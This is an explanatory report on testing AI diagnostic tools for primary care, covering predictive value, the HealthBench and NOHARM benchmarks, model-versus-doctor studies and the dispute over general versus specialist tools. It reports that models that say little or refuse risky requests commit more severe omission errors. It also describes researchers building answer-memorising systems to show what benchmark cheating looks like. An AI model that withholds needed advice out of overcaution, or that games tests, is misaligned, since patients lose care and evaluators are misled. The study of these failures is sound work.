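# Assessing the safety and reliability of AI diagnostic tools in primary care before clinical use

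## The tools, the setting and the ways of counting errors

An AI diagnostic tool is software that suggests diagnoses, urgency or next steps for an individual patient, and either a clinician or the patient may use it. Primary care is the general, first-contact health care that family doctors, nurses and clinical officers provide. The tools used there range from a stethoscope linked to an algorithm to a chatbot that advises people how soon they need a doctor. *The role and utility of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Hunik, Uijen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most are still in pilots or research projects. Nearly everyone agrees that a tool needs testing before patients depend on it, but there is disagreement about which tests are enough. Much of that disagreement concerns what a given tool produces, for whom, and what happens to its error rates when it moves from a hospital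 to a family doctor's surgery.

### Four kinds of tool

Image and signal readers take one kind of measurement and return a narrow answer. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) studied one such tool, a stethoscope, in British general practices. During an ordinary heart examination, it records 15 seconds of heart sounds and of electrocardiogram (ECG, the heart's electrical trace). Three algorithms then each return a yes or a no, one for a weakly pumping heart, one for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and one for diseased valves. The general practitioner (GP, a British family doctor) does everything else. Other tools of this kind check photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma.

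Risk predictors use information already in the practice's records. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2025), in *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*, built theirs on the records of 7.46 million English adults. The algorithms use age, sex, smoking, family history, past diagnoses and symptoms (plus, in one version, routine blood tests) to compute the probability that a patient has an undiagnosed cancer, with separate figures for 15 types. They use logistic regression, which Hunik and colleagues note is called statistics in some papers and machine learning in others, though the label matters little when judging the evidence. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of lung cancer in GPs' clinical notes* describes a more flexible algorithm that uses everything in the GP's file instead of a fixed list of variables, and identifies lung cancer patients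 four months earlier.

Assistants for clinicians have a much wider scope. They run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers free-form questions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's model GPT-4o behind the electronic record at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Each time a clinician completes a field of the record (the complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis, the drugs) and moves on, the software sends the model everything entered so far. If the model finds nothing wrong, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. One such alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

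Triage chatbots deal with patients directly. The NHS in England is adding one to the NHS App, and NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* says it will be available to more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and to all users of the app by April 2028. The tool asks about the problem, basing each question on the previous answer. It then either directs the patient to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians, who decide which patients come first. HTN's trade-press account, *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), describes only the second route, in which a clinician reviews a summary before the practice contacts the patient. Patients can also describe their symptoms to a general chatbot that is not connected to a GP practice. CBS News' *ChatGPT now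 has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI now has a dedicated space in ChatGPT for medical records.

A tool's intended use specifies the patients, users, setting and decision for which it is offered. For the NHS tool, this includes whether a clinician reviews its output before it reaches the patient. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes screening, triage, second reading and confirmation as uses that need different evidence. The same algorithm can be adequate for one use and dangerous for another. The first reader may have caught what a second reader misses, but if a triage tool sends someone to the pharmacy, perhaps nobody looks again. The pilot of the NHS tool, at a practice in Sussex, cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, but this figure does not measure whether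 the tool triaged patients safely. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England has not published even the number of patients who used it.

### Why primary care is a hard setting

Hospital specialists mostly see patients whom someone has already triaged, such as those sent to a cardiologist with a suspected heart problem. GPs often see people with less specific complaints, such as tiredness or pain. Sturmberg and Martin (2026), in *Knowledge Engine, Wisdom System*, put the share of patients with unexplained or undifferentiated symptoms at up to 35%. They say that the diagnosis typically emerges over several visits, which makes time a diagnostic instrument. Good GPs therefore often decline to give a diagnosis at the first visit, even though a tool may be required to produce one.

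Serious disease is also rare in primary care, even among people with alarming symptoms. The studies reviewed in *Causes of chest pain in primary care* (Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues, 2015) varied too much to pool into a single figure, but in the sounder ones acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the unstable angina that can precede one) explained 1.5–3.6% of chest pain in general practice. In an earlier review of 172 studies, nearly all from hospitals, the median was 37%. A tool developed on hospital patients has therefore been trained on a very different population from the one in general practice.

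Short visits affect how the tools are designed. Penda's clinics record over 1,000 visits a day. The company chose a fast model over slower "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because clinicians did not use late advice. Korom and colleagues report that an earlier design checked the record only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. This was too late because the clinician had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

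Primary care records mix free text, codes and numbers, and they have gaps. A blank beside "smoking" may mean that the patient never smoked or that nobody asked. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland found smoking, alcohol, ethnicity and body mass index more completely recorded in their English data than in data from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Their algorithms overestimated the probability of cancer in those three nations, where recorded cancers were also rarer. The gaps may or may not be the cause, but a tool's accuracy can clearly differ somewhat even within the UK.

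### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. To judge how far to believe a particular result, a doctor instead needs the predictive value, which is the chance that a positive or negative result is right. Predictive value depends on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested.

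Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 patients use it. If 1% of them (100 people) have the condition, the tool finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900, or 990 people. A positive result is therefore right 90 times out of 1,080, or 8.3% of the time. If 30% have the condition, the same tool's positive results are right 79% of the time.

| Among 10,000 patients | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 30% |
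|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 100 | 3,000 |
| Cases found | 90 | 2,700 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 300 |
| False alarms | 990 | 700 |
| Positive result is right | 8.3% | 79% |
| Negative result is right | 99.9% | 95% |

At 1% prevalence, 99% of patients are free of the condition before anyone tests them, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is also nearly useless for rare disease, because a tool that never flagged anyone would score 99% at this prevalence.

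Chest pain comes close to the two columns of the table. With the prevalences that Haasenritter and colleagues report, a positive result from this imaginary tool would be right 84% of the time in the hospital studies and 12% to 25% of the time in general practice. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, and they may not be. Haasenritter and colleagues cite a comparison in which the patient's history, treated as a test for coronary heart disease, performed differently in high-prevalence and low-prevalence groups. A likely reason is that patients often reach primary care early in the disease, when the signs are still uncharacteristic (*Coronary heart disease in primary care*, the protocol for another review).

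Published figures for similar devices also differ. In *AI and Primary Care*, a review of 73 studies, Katonai, Arvai and Mesko (2025) list an ECG stethoscope that detects a weakly pumping heart with 92% sensitivity and 80% specificity. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* reports 77.5% sensitivity and 78.3% specificity. The specificities are nearly the same, but the first device would miss about one in twelve patients with the condition, and the second more than one in five.

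A risk predictor's sensitivity can be calculated only after someone picks a threshold. English guidance sets the threshold for cancer referral at a 3% risk. At that threshold, the version of Hippisley-Cox and Coupland's algorithm that does not use blood tests flagged 82.6% of the men and 77.4% of the women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. A lower threshold would catch more of these patients but also send more healthy people for investigation.

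### Kinds of error, and one patient with chest pain

Yes-or-no measures suit a stethoscope that gives a yes-or-no result, but advice can go wrong in more ways. An error of omission is failing to recommend something the patient needed, and an error of commission is recommending something inappropriate. Clinicians make both kinds of error in their ordinary work. The faults that physicians looked for in Penda's records included missing investigations (omission) and inappropriate medication (commission). A tool can add errors of its own. Sturmberg and Martin give the example of a system that recommends more metformin, a diabetes drug, for a woman with borderline kidney function who has tolerated the drug badly before.

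For urgency, the corresponding errors are under-triage, advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage, advising more. An average may not show which error a tool makes. One triage tool in the review by Katonai and colleagues was much better at identifying non-urgent cases (74%) than urgent ones (42%), although missing an urgent case is more dangerous.

A diagnostic tool can name the suspected disease correctly without helping a GP decide what to do. For example, a woman of 60 had twenty minutes of tight chest pain sixteen hours ago and feels well now, and her GP suspects acute coronary syndrome. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, recommends urgent hospital assessment the same day for someone whose last pain was 12 to 72 hours ago. If the pain had come on this morning and the practice had no ECG available, she would be an emergency under the criteria reproduced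 by GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors. If it had been last week and she had no complications, the GP would start with a detailed clinical assessment. The answer "possible acute coronary syndrome" would be correct in all three cases, even though each needs a different response.

Scoring a tool only on its top diagnosis can hide dangerous errors. The most common cause of chest pain in general practice is pain from the muscles and ribs of the chest wall, which accounts for between a quarter and a half of cases in the studies that Haasenritter and colleagues consider reliable. A tool that always put chest wall pain first would score fairly well, but if its users acted on that answer alone, they would send home every patient having a heart attack.

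An assessment should score the decision to send the patient to hospital that day, order a test, or wait with clear instructions about when to come back. *The HEART-GP strategy for ruling out acute coronary syndrome* (Melessen, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2026) describes a current Dutch trial that comes close to doing this. The trial involves no AI and uses a fingerstick blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The result takes eight minutes, and the GP then discharges the patient with safety advice, consults a cardiologist or refers the patient to hospital. The reference standard (the answer that counts as correct and how it is reached) is whether the patient dies, has acute coronary syndrome or has an urgent procedure to reopen the heart's arteries over the next six weeks. Choosing a test is not automatically safe, because troponin can still be low early in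 a heart attack.

The same protocol gives some idea of the performance a tool would have to beat. Dutch GPs refer 40–70% of patients with chest pain, yet initially miss 8–19% of acute coronary cases. *Ruling out acute coronary syndrome in primary care*, another Dutch protocol, reports that only 10–20% of those referred have the syndrome. It puts the prevalence at 4–7%, a little higher than the earlier review does. Treated as a diagnostic test, the GP's referral has a sensitivity of roughly 81–92% and a positive predictive value of 10–20%, which means that GPs over-triage many patients and still under-triage some.

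### The usual stages of evidence

Developers normally begin by testing the tool on stored cases, ideally from places and years not used to build it. They then run it silently, which means it processes live cases alongside normal care but clinicians don't see its output, as in the NHS trial of a chest X-ray reader in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Supervised live use follows, then a controlled trial, then monitoring for as long as the tool stays in service. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out much the same order for tools that help choose heart-rhythm drugs. This order is more a custom than a rule, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes the lack of formal guidance for the silent stage. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that silent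 running cannot directly show how a tool changes clinical decisions.

People disagree about how much testing these tools need before clinical use. Some think expert-level performance on test cases is enough. Others want severe errors counted separately, or tests with information missing, or tests of the tool together with the clinician or patient who will use it. Some are stricter and would wait for studies with real patients, while others would allow limited use sooner, under regulation and monitoring. The underlying disagreement is about how well a tool's results at one stage predict what will happen to patients at the next.

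## The view that expert-level performance on test cases justifies use

The least demanding view is that a tool is ready for patients once it handles written test cases as well as doctors do. Its supporters point to the shortcomings of ordinary care. The Dutch GPs in the previous section, who had no AI, initially missed 8–19% of acute coronary cases. Some people wait a long time for an appointment or live where doctors are scarce, and some diseases get worse during the wait. For these people the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or nothing at all, so the tool shouldn't be compared with a good doctor who has time to spare. Further testing also delays access for patients the tool would have helped, and trials don't count this among their harms. On this view, if models already match doctors on hundreds of written cases, the burden of proof is on those who would delay their use.

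OpenAI comes close to acting on this reasoning. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. The company asked physicians to answer representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses from these physicians and several models, and rated the model GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians. The model also failed less often to mention a warning sign or refer the user to care. OpenAI offers it to all free users, so that "more people can benefit from these improvements". The company also reports that the share of health answers its monitors flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, that doesn't show how many problems remain.

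Hardly anyone defends the view without qualification. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a tool to help people understand lab results, prepare for appointments and decide when to seek care. In *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (Reason, 2026), Elizabeth Nolan Brown wants AI to "do more to assist human doctors" and does not expect it to replace them soon. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes the physician Adam Rodman, who takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. These uses are modest, but once a developer releases a free chatbot, patients can use it for diagnosis whether or not the developer recommends that.

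### From exam questions to graded conversations

The older tests are exams, such as MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, had scored 100%. MedQA therefore cannot show whether any later model is better than Darwin. The format also makes the task easier than diagnosing a real patient, because the right answer is always among the options.

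HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, tests free-form answers. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. For each conversation, physicians listed what a reply should and should not contain, and assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, reports a total of 48,562 criteria across 26 specialties.

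A second model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the reply meets each criterion. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. The tested model's overall score is the average over all conversations.

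Take the woman with chest pain from the previous section, who needed hospital assessment the same day. An invented set of criteria for her question might look like this, with 25 positive points available:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises hospital assessment today | +10 | Yes | No |
| Says to call an ambulance if the pain returns | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about breathlessness, sweating and past heart disease | +5 | No | Yes |
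| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says it is safe to wait a few days | −8 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 20/25 = 80% | 7/25 = 28% |

Reply B rightly scores low. But without the false reassurance, it would have scored 15 out of 25, or 60%, even though it never tells her to go to hospital. Because the total is a sum of points, several small merits can offset one dangerous omission.

Language models also give different replies to the same question. Suppose a model answers her four times and scores 80%, 80%, 100% and 28%. The average is still 72%, even though one of the four replies could have kept her at home with a heart attack. HealthBench therefore also measures worst-case performance. The grader scores several replies to each conversation, and OpenAI averages the lowest score from each conversation. Hers would contribute 28%. This measure reveals inconsistency but not how often the bad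 reply occurs, since one bad reply in four and one in sixteen can produce the same minimum.

OpenAI has since added harder and narrower versions. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that the models of 2025 found difficult, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria on which several physicians agreed. For HealthBench Professional, released in 2026, the company chose 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores out of 100, as corrected in late September:

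| Version | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because a long reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

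OpenAI believes that the best models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on the original HealthBench, where the remaining differences between models reflect quirks in the criteria and grading more than the quality of the answers. If OpenAI is right, the practical maximum is not far above Astra's score of 58, and that score does not mean that 42% of Astra's answers are wrong.

### Models against doctors

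The claim that models match doctors rests mainly on studies in which both work on the same cases. Many of the cases are vignettes, which are written descriptions of a patient. These comparisons from 2025 and 2026 all appear in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*:

| Task, model and year | Cases | Doctors | Doctors' score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a patient's care (GPT-4, 2025) | 5 vignettes | 92 in internal, emergency and primary care medicine | 35.7% | 43.7% |
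| Diagnosis, right answer among ten (PaLM 2, 2025) | 302 published cases | 20 in internal medicine | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis by text chat with actors, first answer right (PaLM 2, 2025) | 159 scenarios | 20 in primary care | 66% | 78% |
| Appropriate plan after a first visit by text chat (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2026) | 100 scenarios | 21 in primary care | 72% | 95% |
| Second opinion in an emergency department, diagnosis right or nearly right (o1, 2026) | 76 real cases | Over 100 across six experiments | 55.3% | 67.1% |
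| Diagnosis from stored emergency records (GPT-4o and o1-preview, 2026) | 311 real cases | 10 hospital doctors | 78.1% | 87.8% |

In another 2026 study, Saab and colleagues added skin photographs, ECGs and clinical documents to the text chat. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included the right diagnosis in its first three suggestions 80% of the time, compared with 68% for 19 primary care physicians.

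The model did better in every comparison. All of these models are much less capable than those on sale in late 2026, so the gap on such cases is probably wider now. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, described a newer system that simulates a panel of experts and works through a case step by step. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

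It is less clear how far these results apply to primary care. In the chat studies, the primary care physicians had to use an unfamiliar text interface and could not examine anyone, whereas text is a language model's normal medium. The complex cases raise a different problem, because GPs usually refer patients with baffling cases to specialists. A GP's skill lies largely in noticing which patients might have something serious, and a set of cases that are all serious does not test this. A model can also beat doctors and still do poorly, as GPT-4 did in the management comparison, where it got less than half of the available marks.

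### Leaked questions, tidy cases and averages

MedQA and HealthBench are public, and developers train models on large amounts of web text, so a model may have seen the questions and answers before the test. Researchers call this contamination. To avoid it, *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities. Of the 38 models tested, 84% did worse on cases dated after their training data ended. One plausible reason is that the models had memorised older test items. Another is that the recommended treatment for some recent cases may be newer than the training data. The best model scored only 39.2%, but that figure depends on how strict the criteria are, and it can't be compared with doctors' performance unless doctors answer the same cases.

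The tidiness of test cases is harder to fix, because whoever writes a vignette has already decided which facts matter. The 302 published cases in the table, for example, contain enough clues to reach the diagnosis, but a patient's first account often does not. At a first visit to a GP, there may be no diagnosis to find yet. Models also do worse on messier material. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* summarises BRIDGE, a project that ran 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest models were unreliable on tasks resembling everyday clinical documentation.

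The emergency department experiment is the best reply, and a good one, because o1 did better than the doctors on 76 real cases. But the study was small, and hospital staff had already questioned the patients and written down their answers. A chatbot that advises patients at home has to get that information itself.

A model with a high average score can also still make rare but serious errors. In NOHARM, a test that uses real requests from primary care to specialists, some models gave potentially severely harmful recommendations in up to 22.2% of cases, and scores on knowledge tests only moderately predicted which models these were. Doctors make rare but serious errors too, which is a fair defence of the models when someone has counted these errors for both, as OpenAI did for missed warning signs, but many test developers never count them.

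An audit of medical benchmarks (standard sets of test items) gives an idea of how common these gaps are. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, built a checklist of 46 criteria called MedCheck and applied it to 56 benchmarks. A language model proposed a score for each criterion, and three researchers with experience in clinical informatics then corrected the scores. The main gaps were these:

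| Gap | Benchmarks, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| No test of how the model handles uncertainty | 51 (91%) |
| No test of whether answers survive small changes to the input | 50 (89%) |
| Nothing done about contamination | 49 (88%) |
| Safety and fairness absent from the design | 25 (45%) |

Only 21 of the 56 benchmarks used scenarios that the auditors considered highly realistic. However, the audit's scoring involved judgement, and the auditors saw only public documents, so a developer who checked for contamination privately would have received no credit. A missing check doesn't make a score wrong, but it means that a buyer who sees a high score on one of these benchmarks usually can't tell whether the model memorised the answers or would have changed them if the questions had been worded slightly differently.

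### The dispute over general and specialist tools

In June 2026 these objections became a public dispute. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Vishwanath worked with Eric Oermann and other colleagues at the New York hospital system NYU Langone. The general models scored higher on both public tests. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4% on MedQA, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and the two specialist tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

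The published peer reviews show how the evidence changed. In the first version, OpenAI had made one of the two tests, the model that graded it and one of the leading models being compared. A reviewer called this "epistemic circularity" and also objected that the models might have been trained on both tests. The revised version replaced the single grader with a vote among three models, though all three were also being compared. It also added a third test of 100 questions that NYU Langone clinicians had asked the hospital's own GPT chatbot during routine care. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them, and three physicians rated each answer. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17.

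This third test is the strongest part of the paper. The questions had never been public, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the result, and all twelve physicians ranked the general models above the specialist tools. But clinicians had originally chosen to put these questions to a GPT chatbot, and that may have favoured general models. The physicians also agreed poorly about individual answers (0.10–0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although they seldom differed by more than one point. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thought that overall ratings like these favour general models because they are more fluent, and OpenEvidence's lowest mark was indeed for clarity. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, which is a fault only if it had a sound answer to give.

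OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its model to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the study and says the researchers disclosed their interests as the rules require. UpToDate objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous reference standard. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

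OpenEvidence's complaint about MedQA would be more convincing if the company did not also advertise with exam scores. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski recalls that the company had earlier announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam, and quotes an investor as saying "if you live by the benchmark, you die by the benchmark". Darwin's perfect MedQA score came about three months after the disputed paper.

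GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% on HealthBench in this study, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 in OpenAI's own testing. The NYU group used 500 single-message prompts and a different grading panel, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A rule requiring, for example, 80% on HealthBench before clinical use would mean very little unless it also specified the prompts and graders.

### What a high score is good for

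Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A tool that gives the woman with chest pain bad advice when the written case includes all the relevant facts is unlikely to do better when she leaves half of them out. Written cases are therefore an easy way to reject weak tools before any patient is at risk. They also help developers compare versions of the same model. OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on other tests it had kept separate, which suggests that the score reflects some general ability and not just practice at one test.

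A high score shows that a model can apply extensive medical knowledge to a well-described patient. This answers the objection that language models lack the knowledge to be useful, and it is a good reason to start a silent trial or supervised use.

Performance on stored cases is a better guide to performance in use for tools that interpret images and signals than for chatbots. The AI stethoscope receives the same kind of recording from an archive as from a patient in the room, so stored recordings from general practice test nearly all of its task. A physician has usually selected the facts in a chatbot's test cases, but in use the chatbot gets them from a worried patient who may not know which ones matter.

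## The view that severe errors must be measured separately

An average score lets good answers make up for bad ones, even though the answers go to different patients. Suppose two tools each advise 1,000 people, and each averages 90%. One loses about 10 points on every reply because it is wordy or omits a follow-up visit. The other gives 900 perfect replies and tells 100 people with a dangerous illness to stay at home. A clinic that looked only at the averages would see no difference. Supporters of this view therefore want developers to separately count severe errors, which are errors that could cause serious harm if someone acted on them. They would reject a tool that makes too many, however high its average.

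Rare errors also barely change an average. If a tool misses one more heart attack in every 1,000 patients, its average score falls by at most 0.1 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.3 points higher than its predecessor on HealthBench, and a gain of that size on ordinary questions would more than offset the drop from missing a dozen more heart attacks per 1,000 patients.

Dangerous answers may also cluster. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) describes a test in which leading models handled children's symptoms correctly almost every time but still gave dangerous advice on particular groups of questions. A model's good record elsewhere does not help a parent whose question falls into one of those groups.

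One argument for relying on averages is that a model that knows more medicine will also make fewer serious mistakes, so a separate count is unnecessary. The NOHARM benchmark is the most thorough attempt so far to test this claim.

### How NOHARM grades an answer

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test built around harm instead of knowledge. The test, enlarged in 2026, is based on 100 real questions that primary care doctors in Stanford's health system had sent electronically to specialists, ten in each of ten specialties. Most of the patients were not acutely ill, but their cases had puzzled their doctors. Specialists checked every case and made small changes or filled in missing details in 61% of them. Physicians also created ten variants of each case by altering the wording or minor details without changing the right advice, which brought the total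 to 1,100 test items.

The answer key is a list of actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a particular blood test, starting a drug at a stated dose or sending the patient to an emergency department. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case. A physician merged the duplicates, which left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians then rated each action without seeing one another's scores, producing 12,747 ratings.

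Their nine-point scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which is used to judge whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, with the World Health Organization (WHO) definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm. Actions that would harm the patient if taken (errors of commission) are at the bottom of the scale, uncertain actions are in the middle, and actions that would harm the patient if not taken (errors of omission) are at the top. Raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so an expensive but harmless test does not count as a severe error.

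One case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma. Five days after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, she had a severe reaction, with bluish skin and unstable blood pressure. She has recovered and wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and giving protective drugs beforehand. Both answers are fluent and detailed, so a grader who rewarded clarity might give them similar scores.

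An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, identifies which of the listed actions a reply recommends. Wu and colleagues then calculate precision, which falls when the reply recommends inappropriate actions, and recall, the share of appropriate actions that the reply covers. Both use severity weights of 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

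The woman with chest pain who needs hospital assessment today shows what the weights do. In this invented key, neither reply recommends anything inappropriate, so precision is 100% for both:

| Appropriate action | Harm if omitted | Weight | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assessment today | Severe | 24 | No | Yes |
| Review her current medicines | Moderate | 8 | Yes | No |
| Measure her blood pressure | Mild | 1 | Yes | No |
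| Test her cholesterol | Mild | 1 | Yes | No |
| Recall without weights | | | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Recall with weights | | | 10/34 = 29% | 24/34 = 71% |
| F1 with weights | | | 45% | 83% |

Without weights, the reply that leaves her at home would win easily. With weights, it loses.

But a weighted score is still an average, and readers can't tell from Reply C's 45% that the missing item was the one that could have saved her life. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the share of cases in which a model made at least one severe error. Supporters of separate measurement want this second figure because good advice on other matters can't lower it.

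Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose a low set at which small changes hardly altered the ranking of the models. The weighted F1 is therefore a reasonable way to rank models. However, they did not find that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so an F1 of 60% has no direct clinical meaning.

### Which models made severe errors, and how

In the July 2026 version, the best model made a severe error in 2.9% of cases and the worst in 24.6%. Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, in which every patient is reassured without any test or treatment. It led to a severe error in 37% of cases, about one and a half times the worst model's rate. Someone who does nothing can hardly make an error of commission, so roughly 37 of the 100 cases must include an action that would be dangerous to omit.

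Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors, so a chatbot that says little and refuses risky requests is not necessarily safe, though people often assume it is. The first version of the study, from December 2025, tested this assumption by measuring restraint, the share of a model's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. The safest models had a moderate level of restraint. A prompt that made models recommend more improved the safety of GPT-5, which recommended little, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, less safe. A developer who tries to make a tool safer by having it say less could therefore increase the number of severe errors.

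Scores on knowledge tests only partly predict severe errors, so counting those errors separately is not redundant. In the first version, safety correlated moderately with test scores (r = 0.61 to 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match), which accounted for about 40% of the differences in safety between models. In a 2026 revision, a typical general benchmark accounted for 53% of the differences in severe error rates across all models, but only 9% among the better half. Part of this drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when the models being compared have similar scores. But clinics choose among the better models, where exam scores do very little to predict severe errors.

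Surprisingly, specialist retrieval tools, which look up medical literature before they answer, ranked above the general models. In Vishwanath's comparison the general models had done better, and on questions from real clinicians the specialist tools did no better than the AI summary above Google's search results. The two studies used different tests, versions and sets of products, so they don't directly contradict each other. General models also needed a prompt asking for a complete plan to do their best on NOHARM, while the retrieval tools did not. A GP who types a bare question into a general chatbot may therefore get a worse answer than the model can give.

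Small changes in wording also lowered scores, even though the right advice stayed the same. Scores fell proportionally more for weaker models, and fell less for the retrieval tools than for the general ones. The safety of the advice a patient receives can therefore depend on how someone phrased the question.

Companies have been quick to advertise these results. Medscape (2026) promotes its own NOHARM score, and Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, announces in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity's product beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Phull's post gives no rate of severe error for the product. A rank is a poor substitute for that rate, because the highest-ranked tool may still be too dangerous for a given use, and several of the top tools may differ only by chance.

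Advertising also gives companies a reason to tune their products to the test. Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. To learn what cheating would look like, they built two systems with access to the public answers. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. No evaluated model showed this pattern.

A model's severe error rate also depends on the instructions and checks around it. Wu and colleagues had a second model review and revise the first one's answer, which reduced severe errors when the final reviewer was the strongest model available. Reviews by a different model helped more than self-review. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on an experiment led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices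 by more than a third, from 16.6% to 10.1%, across 20 models. Testers therefore need to measure the finished product, with its instructions and checks in place, because a rate for "GPT-5.5" may not apply to an app that runs on it.

### MedSafe-Dx and the cost of a missed danger

NOHARM's cases come from doctors who already had a specific question for a specialist. Triage happens earlier, when a practice decides which patients need more than routine care. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), from Cortico Health Technologies, tests that decision. Cortico sells clinical software, so it has a commercial interest in the field.

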